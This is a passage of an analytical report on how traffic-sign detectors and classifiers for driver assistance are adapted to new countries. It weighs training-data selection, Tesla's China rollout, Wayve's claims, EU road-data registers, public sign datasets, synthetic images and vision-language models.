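| Country | No fine-tuning | Random quarter | Quarter chosen by comparing images | Quarter chosen by comparing signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.494 | 0.596 | 0.598 | 0.639 |
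| Sweden | 0.494 | 0.531 | 0.566 | 0.585 |
| France | 0.447 | 0.463 | 0.513 | 0.539 |

If the team trained only on images that contain signs, a quarter of a country's data is about 5,200 images in Poland, 1,900 in Sweden and 1,700 in France. The French detector gained only 0.016 from a random quarter, while the Polish detector gained 0.046 from a random 5%, or about 1,000 images. So a number of images that is enough for one country may be too small for another.

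### How far to trust the figures

After fine-tuning on all the Polish data, the detector scored higher in Poland (0.640) than it had in Germany (0.552). Its Polish score rose by 0.146, two and a half times the original gap of 0.058 between the two countries, so closing that gap can't explain the whole gain. Some of it may come from training for longer and on more images. The detector went through the German images 20 times and then the Polish ones ten times, and the dataset has more Polish images with signs than German ones. The Polish test images may also be easier for a well-trained detector.

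The team could have separated these causes by training the detector for ten more rounds on German images and then testing it in Poland. They also don't report how the detector scored on German images after the fine-tuning. A manufacturer would want that score, because drivers may take cars sold in Poland into Germany.

The comparison between selection methods is fairer, since they all used the same number of images and the same training. Choosing images by comparing signs beat choosing them at random in all nine comparisons, which covered every share of the Polish data and both other countries. That would be unlikely if the method had no effect, even though the Polish runs are not fully independent.

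The reason it works is less certain. The score adds up the differences over all the signs at a place, so a junction with six slightly unusual signs can outrank a country road with one completely new sign. The selected images may therefore contain more signs, and the extra labelled examples would help the detector even if none were unfamiliar. Each new place name on a direction sign also raises the score, though place names hardly matter for finding a sign. Wu and colleagues did not compare their method with picking the places with the most signs, which would have been useful.

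They also found that 75% of the Polish data gave a better score than all of it (0.667 against 0.640), and suggest that the full set contains repetition and errors. That is possible, but chance is an equally good explanation. They report only one score for each setting. When data was chosen at random, the score was 0.023 lower with 75% of the data than with 50%, although more data should help. If scores can vary that much by chance, a lead of 0.027 is weak evidence. Scores from several runs with different random choices would settle the matter.

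The experiment differed most from practice in that the team did no driving. They chose from images that other people had already recorded, because repeated trips abroad would have been too expensive for a research project. Their method needed three quarters fewer images, which reduces labelling by the same proportion. It would reduce driving by less, because a car visiting 5,000 scattered places would pass many of the others on the way. On the other hand, a real search could cover every street-view image in Poland and might find rarer signs than the dataset contains.

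A test drive would also show that some signs are gone. In one example from the study, a direction sign visible on Mapillary was no longer there when the camera car passed.

All these scores are for detection. The detector learned to find Polish signs, but the experiment doesn't show how many images a classifier needs to identify each sign's type.

### The price of searching a country

Wu and colleagues estimate that the search costs about $2,000 per 100,000 km of road. With one image every 20 metres, 100,000 km gives five million images. They count 200 tokens per image, a token being a word or part of a word, and a price of $2 per million tokens:

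5,000,000 images × 200 tokens × $2 / 1,000,000 = $2,000

The estimated cost for a whole national road network is about $8,600 in Poland, $11,500 in Sweden and $21,100 in France, excluding image storage and downloads.

The estimate of 200 tokens per image looks low. The team's instructions to the model are about 150 words long and full of brackets and quotation marks, which also count as tokens, and the image and the answer add more. At 1,000 tokens per image, processing 100,000 km would cost $10,000, which is still probably much less than the cost of 250 days of driving. The model takes about five seconds per image, so processing five million images one at a time would take 289 days. The team therefore submitted images in large batches.

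### Tesla's Chinese update

Tesla had about two million cars in China but could not use their recordings. The Standard's *Tesla working with Baidu to improve assisted driving system in China*, a Reuters report from March 2025, explains that Chinese law requires companies to store such data in the country and seek approval before sending it abroad. The US government also did not allow Tesla to train its software in China.

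In January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors, "They won't currently allow us to transfer training video outside of China" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*). Tesla's engineers were instead using videos of Chinese streets from the internet. Bloomberg's *Tesla prepares to deploy long-awaited self driving features in China* (Fan, 2025) gives the same account. Musk repeated it when the update came out in late February, adding that Tesla had trained the system in a simulator (TMTPost, 2025, *Elon Musk Says Tesla Trained Self-Driving Tech in China Using Internet Videos*).

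A model can learn what Chinese signs look like from public videos, but these come from unknown cameras and usually don't record how the driver steered or whether the manoeuvre was legal. Musk named bus lanes as one of the biggest difficulties, because cars may use them only at certain hours and a mistake brings an automatic fine. A simulator can produce any number of bus lanes, but somebody has to program the right hours for each.

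The new version made many errors of this kind. Shine's *One night in Beijing* reports that the car blogger Chen Zhen received seven fines on one test drive, for driving in bicycle lanes, crossing solid lines and going straight from turning lanes. The review platform Dongchedi compared a Tesla with two Chinese cars.

| Car | Driver interventions | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model Y | 24 | 34 |
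| AITO M9 | 12 | 14 |
| Li Auto L7 | 9 | 14 |

A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the software had not been trained enough for Chinese roads. That fits the results, but one anonymous source and one comparison don't prove it. The cars also differ in their sensors and software, and the Chinese ones still committed 14 violations each.

Reuters also reported that the Chinese technology company Baidu had sent engineers to help Tesla use its map data on lane markings and traffic lights. Tesla disputed this, saying the two companies worked together only on map navigation, according to Liao (2025), in *Tesla Reportedly Says Baidu Tie-Up Is on China Map Navigation, Not FSD*. Better lane data would have addressed the errors behind several of Chen's fines, since a map can record which lanes are for turning.

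In March 2025 Tesla paused a free trial of the system and said it would release the software after completing regulatory approval. Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025) notes that the industry ministry had just begun to require approval for such software updates, so the pause does not prove that the authorities objected to the errors.

In February 2026, Tesla vice president Grace Tao confirmed that the company had built an AI training centre in China so that recordings no longer need to leave the country, according to Gasgoo's *Tesla Establishes AI Training Center in China, Escalating Autonomous Driving Localization Battle*. The same article describes a 2024 Chinese rule requiring geographic data collected for maps to go directly to licensed map producers. Foreign manufacturers can use such a licence only through a Chinese partner, according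 to KrASIA's *Tesla to work with Baidu in push to offer self-driving tech*, so any that record Chinese roads face similar limits.

On 4 December 2026 Tesla announced an upgrade for selected models in China that extends assisted driving from motorways to city streets. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) calls it a major step, but TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) notes that the release doesn't establish that regulators have granted broader approval. Tesla warns that the system may fail to recognise traffic lights and road signs accurately, according to Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*.

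Dongchedi could now repeat its comparison. Fewer violations would suggest that local training helped, although the software has changed in other ways since 2025 and the upgrade runs only on Tesla's newer computer.

### A developer's own figures

Wayve, a London company that develops driving software for car manufacturers, says it can adapt its software to a new country with little local data. All the figures below are the company's claims.

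Wayve moved its system from Britain to the United States with 500 hours of American driving data, collected over eight weeks. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says the system then came close to its performance in Britain and had adapted to American signs and traffic laws. At an average of 40 km/h, 500 hours is about 20,000 km, four times the distance of Belgium's test of FSD. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that performance improved fivefold after the first 100 hours and 40-fold after another 400.

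The practical meaning of such multiples depends on the starting point. If a driver had to intervene every kilometre at first, a 40-fold improvement would still mean frequent interventions, one every 40 km. The multiples also don't separate the gain from handling signs better from the gain from adapting to driving on the other side of the road.

Wayve says its system's performance in Japan doubled within a month with 1% local data. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) notes that this is measured by Wayve's internal metric, so outsiders can't check it or compare it with an AP score. After three months, Wayve had a new version with 2% Japanese data. According to EVMagz, its largest gain was in Japan, at up to 275%, and its smallest in Britain, at up to 150%, with Germany (190%) and the United States (210%) in between. Japanese roads can hardly have taught the system much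 about Britain, so other changes to the model or its data probably explain a good part of these gains. Another developer also can't use the 2% figure to plan its data collection without knowing the total hours, because 2% is 200 hours out of 10,000 but 2,000 out of 100,000.

Wayve (2025) also describes a tour of 90 cities with a single model, including cities for which the company had no data. Slides by Wayve list Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan among the cities missing from the training data, and Seattle and Vancouver among those for which partners had supplied a little. But a city missing from the data may still be in a country the data covers, and a car that has learned Italian signs in Milan will recognize most of those in Varese. By 2026 the model had trained on data from more than 70 countries, according to Wayve's investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

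### When to stop collecting

A manufacturer can add local images in batches and stop when the score on separate test images no longer rises. In the Polish experiment, the first 5% of images chosen by comparing signs raised AP by 0.076, while doubling the share from 25% to 50% added only 0.008.

A model's average performance can level off even when it has hardly seen some signs. If a sign appears once every 1,000 km of road, a car on random routes has to drive about 50,000 km to record 50 examples. A list of known locations, from street-view images or an official register, shortens that drive considerably.

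The final test must use signs that were not in the training data, since a model may read a sign correctly only because it has seen that one before. For a manufacturer to be 95% confident that its system misreads fewer than 5% of a country's no-entry signs, the system has to read 59 randomly chosen ones without a mistake. A system that misreads 5% would do this less than 5% of the time. If the system misreads one, the sample has to grow to 93, with no further mistakes. Testing 20 types of sign where a mistake could be fatal therefore means visiting at least 1,180 signs.

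## Can governments and public datasets supply the missing data?

Finding 59 no-entry signs in a new country is much easier with an official list of where they stand. Some governments keep a database, called a sign register, that lists where signs stand or records the speed limit of each road. They also have official drawings of their signs, and some publish labelled photographs of roads.

A camera model can train directly only on photographs. Drawings show a sign's design but not how it looks through a wet windscreen at 50 metres, and registers contain positions and limits but no pictures.

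| What governments hold | What it contains | Main uses for a manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Official drawings | The design of each sign, sometimes with its meaning | Defining the model's classes, helping people label photographs, generating training images |
| Sign registers | Where signs stand or which limit applies on each road | Checking or replacing a camera reading, finding signs to photograph |
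| Labelled road images | Photographs with a rectangle and a class for each sign | Training and testing the camera model |

### Drawings and what they leave out

Many countries have no complete public catalogue of their signs, according to *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification*. The Mapillary team therefore collected thousands of sign drawings from Wikimedia Commons, a free online image library, and used them to label photographs from around the world.

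Labellers can't be expected to memorise thousands of signs, so the team trained a small network to suggest the right drawing. Software scaled, rotated and skewed the drawings and pasted them onto random backgrounds. The network learned from these images to turn each sign into a list of 128 numbers, with similar lists for drawings of the same kind of sign. When a labeller opened a photographed sign, the software showed the closest drawings first. The labeller made the final choice and could search by text if no suggestion fitted.

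This shows that drawings are useful for labelling, but not that a network trained on them could read signs in a car, where nobody corrects its suggestions.

A drawing also doesn't explain what the driver has to do. The EU's *Catalogue of road signs*, the list used to approve speed assistance, partly solves this by giving the limit for each sign. But for the sign that ends a 50 km/h limit, the entry in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021) is just the letter N, which stands for the national limit on that class of road. A car that recognises the sign correctly may still need a map or register to identify the class of road.

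### Norway's road database

Norway's national road database covers public, private and forest roads and includes road signs and speed limits, according to the government's data catalogue, data.norge.no. Users may have to register, but anyone can. The road authority, Statens vegvesen, offers the data through *NVDB Read (National Road Database)* under the *Norwegian Licence for Open Government Data*, which lets users copy and distribute it if they credit the source. So a foreign manufacturer can use the database on the same terms as a Norwegian company. The licence excludes liability for the quality of the data, so a manufacturer can't hold the road authority liable for a wrong speed limit.

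Statens vegvesen's *NVDB TN-ITS Export API* (2026) describes a second service, which the authority launched in January 2026. It provides a complete copy of the data every month and the changes every day, in a European exchange format. The data covers speed limits, road names, road numbers and maximum vehicle heights, and may include roads that are still under construction. If a new road runs beside an old one, the software could place the car on the wrong one.

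Even with daily updates, a new limit can take more than a day to reach a car, because someone has to enter the change in the database, a map supplier has to process it, and the car has to download the new map. The EU's speed-assistance rules require map updates only once a year. If a country changed 2% of its speed limits each year at a steady rate, a car with yearly updates would have about 2% of the limits wrong just before each update and 1% on average, even if the register were always correct.

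### What EU countries have to share

Since January 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670 supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2022) has required road authorities to share traffic data through a single access point in each country. The Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2022) classes speed limits as crucial, so the duty covers all public roads. Sign positions are in a lower category, for which the duty covers only the main roads until the end of 2027. Statens vegvesen, Norway's public roads administration, set out the same timetable in a consultation paper, although Norway is not an EU member.

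The duty applies only to data that an authority already has in machine-readable form, so a town that keeps its speed limits in paper files doesn't have to digitise them. Authorities must update their data soon enough for it to be used reliably and, where possible, announce changes in advance, but the regulation sets no fixed deadline for updates.

Any data user in the EU can obtain the data on equal terms, but may need a licence and have to pay a fee. The regulation is intended mainly for traffic-information services. Other uses, such as checking camera readings or labelling training images, depend on the data holder's terms. A manufacturer outside the EU would probably get the data through a European subsidiary or buy it as part of a commercial map.

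A 2023 EU directive, published on EUR-Lex, adds deadlines for speed-limit data. Data for the core European road network is due by the end of 2025 for new or changed limits and by the end of 2027 for older ones. The deadlines for other motorways, busy main roads and the streets of major cities are a year later. But countries may leave out city streets with no more than 7,000 vehicles a day. Many residential 30 km/h streets are probably that quiet, so the deadlines may not apply to streets like the one in Brussels where the Tesla sped.

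The European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026) describes the data on traffic rules as uneven and sometimes limited. France and Slovakia supply only fixed speed limits, so a car can't use their data to check an electronic sign that changes with traffic or weather. The Netherlands reports complete data on emission zones but none on other zones with special rules. Most countries reported no active checks on whether authorities and companies comply. A manufacturer therefore has to examine each country's data separately, even though every EU country has an access point.

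### The camera reads 50 and the register says 30

Suppose a car enters a street where the register gives a limit of 30 km/h but the camera reads 50. The authorities may have recently changed the limit, perhaps with a temporary sign. Or the camera may have misread a 30 or picked up a sign meant for another road.

According to the introduction to the EU's speed-assistance regulation, reproduced by Lexaris, a real sign with a number "should always take precedence over any other in-vehicle available information". But the car has only the camera's reading of the sign, which may be wrong. If the camera reads 50 and the register lists 30, the principle supports 50 if the sign really shows 50, but supports the register's limit if the camera misread a 30.

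The right choice depends on how often each source is wrong. Take 10,000 streets for which the register says 30, and suppose that 100 of them now have a limit of 50. If the camera reads 95% of the 50 signs correctly, it reports 50 on 95 of these streets. If it also misreads 1% of the 30 signs as 50, it reports 50 on another 99 streets, where the limit is still 30. Only 95 of the 194 readings of 50 are then right, or 49%. In general:

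probability that 50 is right = c × r / (c × r + (1 − c) × m)

c is the share of these streets whose actual limit is 50, r is the share of 50 signs the camera reads correctly, and m is the share of 30 signs it misreads as 50. The table keeps r at 95% and varies c and m. All the figures are illustrative.

| Situation | Limit is really 50 (c) | 30 misread as 50 (m) | Probability that 50 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
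| Very reliable camera, no reported change | 1% | 0.1% | 91% |
| Fairly reliable camera, no reported change | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| Unfamiliar sign design, no reported change | 1% | 5% | 16% |
| Unfamiliar sign design, but the authority has reported a temporary change that often raises the limit to 50 | 50% | 5% | 95% |

When the camera's reading conflicts with the recorded speed limit, the limit has probably changed if the camera reads that country's signs reliably. If the camera often confuses them, it has more likely misread the sign. A manufacturer therefore needs to measure how often the camera confuses signs in each country before deciding how much weight to give its readings there.

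Driving at 50 where the limit is 30 is also more dangerous than keeping to 30 where 50 is allowed, because the car could hit a pedestrian it would have stopped for at the lower speed. Driving too slowly loses a little time and may annoy the driver behind. When the evidence for the two limits is close to even, the software could show the driver the 50 it has read but keep the car at 30 until a second sign confirms the higher limit or the driver accepts it.

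A temporary sign is more likely to cause the opposite conflict, since roadworks usually lower a limit. If the camera reads 30 and the register lists 50, the car should normally follow the camera, slowing gently in case the reading is wrong. The software shouldn't wait for a roadworks report to confirm the sign, because the 2023 directive doesn't require data on temporary traffic measures until the end of 2028, and then only for the main European routes. The lack of a report on a city street is therefore poor evidence that there is no new sign.

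The car should use the register's limit when the camera has no current sign to read, for example after a junction that ends the previous limit. The register could also have helped the driver whose MG showed a 40 mph roadworks limit for 40 miles, if the car had returned to the registered limit after passing several junctions without another 40 sign. A map can even work without a camera, as it did in New York's speed-assistance devices, which still reduced speeding considerably.

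In Brussels, a Tesla correctly read a speed limit of 30, but 50 then replaced it. If the 50 came from a map, a rule that gives precedence to a newly read lower limit would have prevented the error.

### What road authorities can change

Road authorities can prevent some conflicts by keeping signs readable and registers correct. The introduction to the speed-assistance regulation, on EUR-Lex, lists missing, vandalised and badly placed signs among the causes of ambiguous limits. Fixing these signs would help every car that passes, including those that no longer get software updates.

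Electronic signs flash too fast for drivers to notice, but a camera may take its picture while the lights are dark. If a sign flashes 100 times a second and is lit half the time, each dark period lasts 5 milliseconds, long enough for a whole 2-millisecond exposure. The EU catalogue therefore specifies at least 1,000 flashes a second, which would shorten the dark periods to half a millisecond. But the catalogue is for approving cars, so it doesn't by itself require cities to replace their older signs.

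Cars can help authorities find errors in their registers. Delegated Regulation 2022/670 requires companies that use the data to report inaccuracies without delay, and authorities to correct them in a timely manner. If 100 cars read a speed limit of 50 on a street registered as 30, someone should check the sign. The authority shouldn't change the register on that evidence alone, because cars with the same software may all misread an unfamiliar design in the same way. A photograph or readings from another manufacturer's cars would be better evidence.

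### The Mapillary collection

Government portals supplied some of the images in TS-1M, and South Korea has a public platform for AI training data called AI Hub. A foreign manufacturer has to check whether it may download such data and take it abroad. Companies and researchers also publish open collections, and Mapillary's covers almost all inhabited parts of the world.

It contains about 52,000 fully labelled photographs with 257,541 signs. The team aimed to take 20% of the images from each of North America, Europe and Asia, 15% each from South America and Oceania, and 10% from Africa. Trained labellers drew a rectangle around every sign whose shorter side was more than ten pixels. When a second person checked 5,000 images, 0.5% of the rectangles needed correcting and 0.89% of the signs had been missed.

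The labels are less complete for classification than for detection. Only about 88,000 of the signs, roughly a third, belong to one of the 400 named classes. The rest include direction signs, signs too unclear to identify and signs outside the list. The team's classifier has a general class, "other sign", for those outside the list. It can therefore mark a local sign as unlisted but can't determine its meaning.

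To find out whether the Mapillary signs help with other data, the team compared detectors pretrained on them with detectors pretrained on ImageNet, a general image collection. The team fine-tuned both on the same target images, with half as many rounds of training for the Mapillary version. The table gives AP on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Target images | Longest side of the image | Starting from ImageNet | Starting from Mapillary signs | Gain |
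|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese signs (TT100K) | 2,048 pixels | 91.27 | 97.60 | 6.33 |
| Mapillary's older worldwide collection | 2,048 pixels | 64.00 | 68.29 | 4.29 |
| Mapillary's older worldwide collection | 4,000 pixels | 72.90 | 76.31 | 3.41 |

The paper puts the gain at 4 to 6 points. On the Chinese images, the improvement closed nearly three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. The average score for finding and naming signs across the Chinese sign classes rose from 89.9 to 93.4 with the better detector, and to 95.7 when the classifier had also trained on Mapillary's signs.

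A manufacturer would probably gain less, because its detector is already trained on many road signs, whereas the comparison detector was first trained on general photographs. The results show that Mapillary's worldwide images make a good starting point for local training, but not whether they can replace local images, because the team also fine-tuned on the target collections' own training images.

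### More labels from the same signs

The Mapillary team extended the collection by another 53,000 photographs without more labelling by hand. Their software did this in four steps:

1. It compared overlapping photographs of the same street to work out where each camera had been.
2. It used these positions to match a sign labelled by hand with detections in nearby photographs.
3. It checked that the matched detections all pointed to the same place.
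4. It copied the label to the new photographs.

The extra images raised average accuracy across all classes by only 0.6 points, but by 1 to 4 points for the rarest classes. A few more views of the same physical sign evidently help when a class has few examples.

A sign register could supply the first label in this process. If the Norwegian database lists one sign at a junction and the detector finds one sign in a photograph of it, the software can copy the class from the database to the photograph. A person would still need to check a sample of the labels, because two signs on one post are easy to mix up and an outdated entry would train the model on a wrong label.

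### Countries with few public images

Besides Mapillary's collection, Zhao and colleagues' comparison table of sign datasets lists 21 public collections, each from a single country. It groups them by region, with Russia under Europe.

| Region | Countries with a listed collection | Sign images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 7 | 209,532 | 58% |
| South and East Asia | 5 | 66,042 | 18% |
| North America | 2 | 44,246 | 12% |
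| Turkey and Iran | 2 | 37,670 | 10% |
| South America | 1 | 3,351 | 1% |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Oceania | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Japan and South Korea have no listed collection either, although both have large car markets. Brazil is the only South American country listed, so the continent's Spanish-speaking countries are missing. TS-1M does contain some African images from other sources.

Even a country on the list may have too few images to train a classifier. Canada's collection has 204 images for 39 classes, about five per class, and Britain's covers only eight classes. Russia's is the largest, with more than 100,000 images, but the Mapillary paper reports that they come from video and show only 15,630 different signs. Each sign appears about seven times on average, which adds less variety than images of seven different signs would.

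Mapillary's collection only partly fills these gaps. If the team met its target for Africa, about 5,200 of the fully labelled photographs come from there. An even spread over 54 countries would give each country fewer than 100 photographs, with perhaps 160 signs in the named classes. A manufacturer could use them to check whether its detector finds African signs at all, but they are too few to train a classifier for one country's rare signs.

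### What the manufacturer still has to record

A manufacturer may be unable to use a public collection because of its licence, however good the data is. Mapillary's collection is free for academic research, but a manufacturer would need separate permission to use it in a product. The same problem arises with larger sets such as TS-1M, which includes images from Mapillary and many other collections, so a company would have to check the terms of each source.

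Public photographs also may not match the camera in the car. Mapillary's come from more than 200 camera makers, which helps a detector cope with variety, but the car's camera may still differ from all of them. Image size alone matters a lot. When the team reduced the longest side of its test images from 4,000 to 2,048 pixels, the AP of the smaller of its two detectors fell from 87.8 to 80.1 overall, and from 72.9 to 52.1 on small signs. The overall loss is larger than any of the gains from training on Mapillary's signs first. A manufacturer can shrink public images to imitate its own camera, but it needs recordings from that camera to check that the imitation is good enough.

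Consent is a smaller problem for signs than for people. Mapillary's volunteers chose to share their photographs, but the passers-by in them did not. A manufacturer that needs only signs can keep the cropped signs and delete the rest. A pedestrian detector needs images of people, which a sign register can't provide.

Outdated data is a bigger problem in a sign register than in an image collection. A photograph of a sign removed years ago can still help train a model to recognize that design, but an outdated register entry can make the car display the wrong speed limit. Photographs become misleading when a country changes its sign designs. This will happen in parts of Latin America as blue signs replace red-rimmed ones under the revised Vienna Convention, and public collections will contain mostly the old design for years.

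The final test also needs new recordings, because the model may already have trained on the public images. In Norway, a manufacturer could pick 59 no-entry signs at random from the national database and drive past each one with its own camera.

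## What can be done with little or no local data?

If a manufacturer has no recordings from a country and finds no usable public collection, it can let its existing classifier label foreign photographs, generate images from official drawings, build on signs from other countries, or use a vision-language model that matches a sign to a description. If none of these works well enough, the software can show nothing.

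### Letting the classifier teach itself

Self-training needs photographs from the new country, but no one has to label them. Hillebrand, Wöhler and colleagues, from the car maker Daimler and two German universities, tried it on Austrian and Swiss signs in *Semi-supervised Training Set Adaption to Unknown Countries for Traffic Sign Classifiers* (2011). They used 12 classes of round signs, mainly speed limits, overtaking bans and the signs that end them. Their classifier worked on greyscale images of only 17 by 17 pixels.

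1. The team trained the classifier on 6,000 labelled German images.
2. Software picked a batch of unlabelled foreign images, for example 100, about which the classifier was neither very sure nor very unsure.
3. The classifier labelled them.
4. The team added the images and their new labels to the training set and retrained the classifier.
5. They repeated steps 2 to 4 until they had used all the foreign images.

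The table shows how many signs the classifier read correctly in each country, along with results for images the team generated from official drawings.

| Training data | Austria | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| German photographs | 88.1% | 85.3% |
| German photographs and self-labelled local ones | 93.1% | 81.5% |
| The same, with people labelling about 600 of the local ones | 95.3% | 84.4% |
| German photographs and images generated from local drawings | 95.2% | 94.9% |
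| German photographs, generated images and self-labelled local photographs | 95.7% | 95.2% |
| Images generated from local drawings only | 87.7% | 95.4% |
| Local photographs labelled by people | 96.3% | 89.2% |

In Austria, self-training closed about three fifths of the gap to a classifier trained on labelled Austrian photographs, but in Switzerland it made the classifier worse. About 15% of the labels it gave Austrian images were wrong, compared with 31% for Swiss images. Hillebrand and colleagues blame the Swiss photographs, many of which were poor and only 11 of which showed the 70 km/h sign.

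Retraining a classifier on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. Suppose it labels 100 images of a foreign sign and gets 80 right. Retraining on all 100 mostly reinforces the correct reading, and the classifier may then read some of the other 20 correctly too. If it gets only 20 right, the wrong labels outnumber the right ones, and retraining makes the mistake more likely. Accepting only confident labels doesn't prevent this, because a classifier can be confident and wrong about an unfamiliar design.

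In *Traffic Sign Classifier Adaption by Semi-supervised Co-training*, Hillebrand, Kreßel and colleagues (2012) tried to break this cycle by having two different types of classifier label images for each other. They used this method to adapt German classifiers to Italian signs. When people had labelled a tenth of the 14,000 Italian images, the pair reached 88%. The better of the two reached 89% on its own, but its results varied more from run to run. A pair trained on correctly labelled Italian photographs reached 94%.

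Without any human-labelled Italian photographs, the pair started from generated Italian images and German photographs and reached only 81%. Generated Italian images alone had given 83%, so the self-labelled photographs brought no benefit. Many classifiers did best before they had used all the images, some before they had used half. A manufacturer could stop at that point, but would need correctly labelled test images to find it.

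Self-training also can't add a class. The classifier would label every Australian kangaroo sign as something else and then learn from that label.

### Generating images from official drawings

An official drawing comes with the correct label, which self-training lacks. Software can turn it into training images in a few steps:

1. It rotates, tilts and resizes the drawing, and varies its colours and brightness.
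2. It pastes the result onto a background photograph.
3. It saves the sign's position and class as the label.
4. It adds blur or noise to imitate a real camera.

*Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images* (2020) uses arbitrary photographs unrelated to driving as the backgrounds. The method can also produce the same number of images for every class, so a rare sign gets as many as a common speed-limit sign.

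In the Daimler experiment, drawings worked better than self-training. Adding 6,000 generated images to the German photographs raised accuracy to about 95% in both Austria and Switzerland, without any local photographs. Adding self-training as well raised it by only 0.5 points in Austria and 0.3 in Switzerland. A manufacturer with no local data should therefore probably start with drawings.

Drawings alone did much worse in Austria, at 87.7%. The generated images varied in size, rotation, position and camera angle, but none showed dirt on the sign or branches in front of it. The classifier probably learned to handle these from the German photographs. In Switzerland, drawings alone beat local photographs, but that result owes more to the poor photographs than to the drawings. The experiments are also old and used a small classifier with only 12 classes. Drawings might help a current network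 either more or less.

Researchers have since made the images more realistic. Maletzky and colleagues swapped the pictograms in photographed signs and matched the new ones to the original colours and perspective. But they made their test images the same way, so the models' high scores don't show how well they would read real photographs.

Another approach uses a neural network to make a pasted drawing of a sign look like part of the photograph. *Road images augmentation with synthetic traffic signs using neural networks* (2021) reports that such images improved detection and classification, especially for rare classes. However, a network that generates signs must learn from photographs, and *Synset Signset Germany* (2025) points out that photographs of rare signs are hard to collect.

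### Aligning countries and learning from a few examples

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it chooses a class. If German and Polish warning signs produce very different features, a classifier trained on the German ones will struggle with the Polish ones. Feature alignment trains the network to make the two sets of features more alike. It needs labelled images from the source country but only unlabelled ones from the target country. In its basic form, training reduces the sum of two terms:

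total error = classification error on source images + λ × difference between source and target features

λ sets the weight given to the alignment. *Cross-Country Traffic Sign Understanding via Attention Enhanced Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) used labelled signs from China only and reports accurate recognition of signs from other countries, including Germany and Iran.

Alignment assumes that the two countries have roughly the same signs in the same proportions. If signs for a speed limit of 60 make up a tenth of the source images and half of the target images, forcing the features to match can push some of these signs towards another class. A sign with no counterpart in the source country may end up among the features of a known class, and the classifier will then misread it with more confidence than before.

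A manufacturer with a few labelled local images can train a detector on them. In *FUSED-Net*, Rahman, Asad and colleagues (2024) trained a detector to find and name 15 classes of Bangladeshi signs using one to ten examples of each.

1. They started with a detector trained on COCO's everyday photographs.
2. They trained it on 14,416 images of German, American and Slovenian signs.
3. They fine-tuned the whole network on the few Bangladeshi examples, along with copies in altered colours.
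4. To classify a sign, the network compared the direction of its features with that of each class and ignored their size, which can vary a lot when there are few examples.

The table gives average precision, from 0 to 100, averaged over the 15 classes. The measure is strict because rectangles that don't fit the sign closely also lower the score.

| Training | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples | 10 examples |
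|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting detector, fine-tuned | 10.4 | 18.8 | 26.6 | 38.6 |
| With the changes in steps 3 and 4 | 13.0 | 22.2 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| With foreign signs as well (step 2) | 26.6 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 54.4 |

Most of the gain came from the foreign signs. With them, the method did as well on three Bangladeshi examples per class as it did on ten without them. When it had ten examples but no foreign signs, it scored slightly below YOLOv8, a standard detector that reached 45.5 after fine-tuning. A manufacturer with signs from many countries therefore already has the most useful data.

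Even the best version is far from ready for use in a car. With ten examples per class, it found 63% of the signs, and only 54% of its detections were right. Averaged over the four settings, the 60 km/h sign scored 57, but the sharp right bend warning scored only 22. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a few examples aren't enough to teach the model the small differences between arrows.

### Matching a sign to a description

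Vision-language models might need no local photographs, because they can compare a sign with a written description. Gan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* with several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, without training any of them on road signs.

Before the car drives anywhere, the model describes the official drawing of each sign by its shape, colours and composition. Experts also pick out pairs of signs that are easy to confuse, and the model describes how they differ. Each description takes about 0.3 seconds, so describing the drawings of 200 signs would take about a minute.

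The software cuts the sign out of the camera image. The model describes the surrounding scene, names ten possible signs, and chooses one by comparing the cropped sign with the descriptions. With this method, GPT-4o read between 85% and 97% of the signs correctly in five collections from Germany, Belgium, China and Japan. The descriptions helped it recognise a Japanese sign that ends a 40 km/h limit, which it had mistaken for an ordinary speed limit sign without them.

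Zhao and colleagues got a very different result with TS-1M, their collection of 454 classes of signs. Without training on road signs, the vision-language models CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA read only 7% to 18% of the signs correctly. The two studies can be compared because both tested LLaVA 1.5.

| Model and instructions | Germany, 43 classes | Yokohama | TS-1M, 454 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no descriptions | 32% | 11% | 11% |
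| LLaVA with descriptions | 55% | 36% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no descriptions | 89% | 49% | not tested |
| GPT-4o with descriptions | 93% | 85% | not tested |

The choice of model makes the largest difference on the German signs. Without any descriptions, GPT-4o's accuracy on them was 57 percentage points higher than LLaVA's. Zhao and colleagues tested only older, smaller models, so their result doesn't show how GPT-4o would do on TS-1M.

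Accuracy also depends on how many classes the model has to choose from. A random guess is right 2.3% of the time with 43 classes and 0.2% with 454, and a longer list contains more signs that look alike. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 32% on the German signs to 11% on TS-1M. But it was also only 11% on the Yokohama signs, which presumably belong to far fewer than 454 classes, so the number of classes isn't the only cause.

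The two teams also wrote different kinds of descriptions. Those in TS-1M explain where a sign stands and what rule it expresses, and they added only 3 to 7 points. Gan and colleagues describe what the sign looks like. In Yokohama, their appearance descriptions alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49% to 82%, while a description of the surrounding scene raised it by only one point. Telling a model that a sign bans overtaking doesn't help it recognise the sign unless it is also told that the sign shows two cars.

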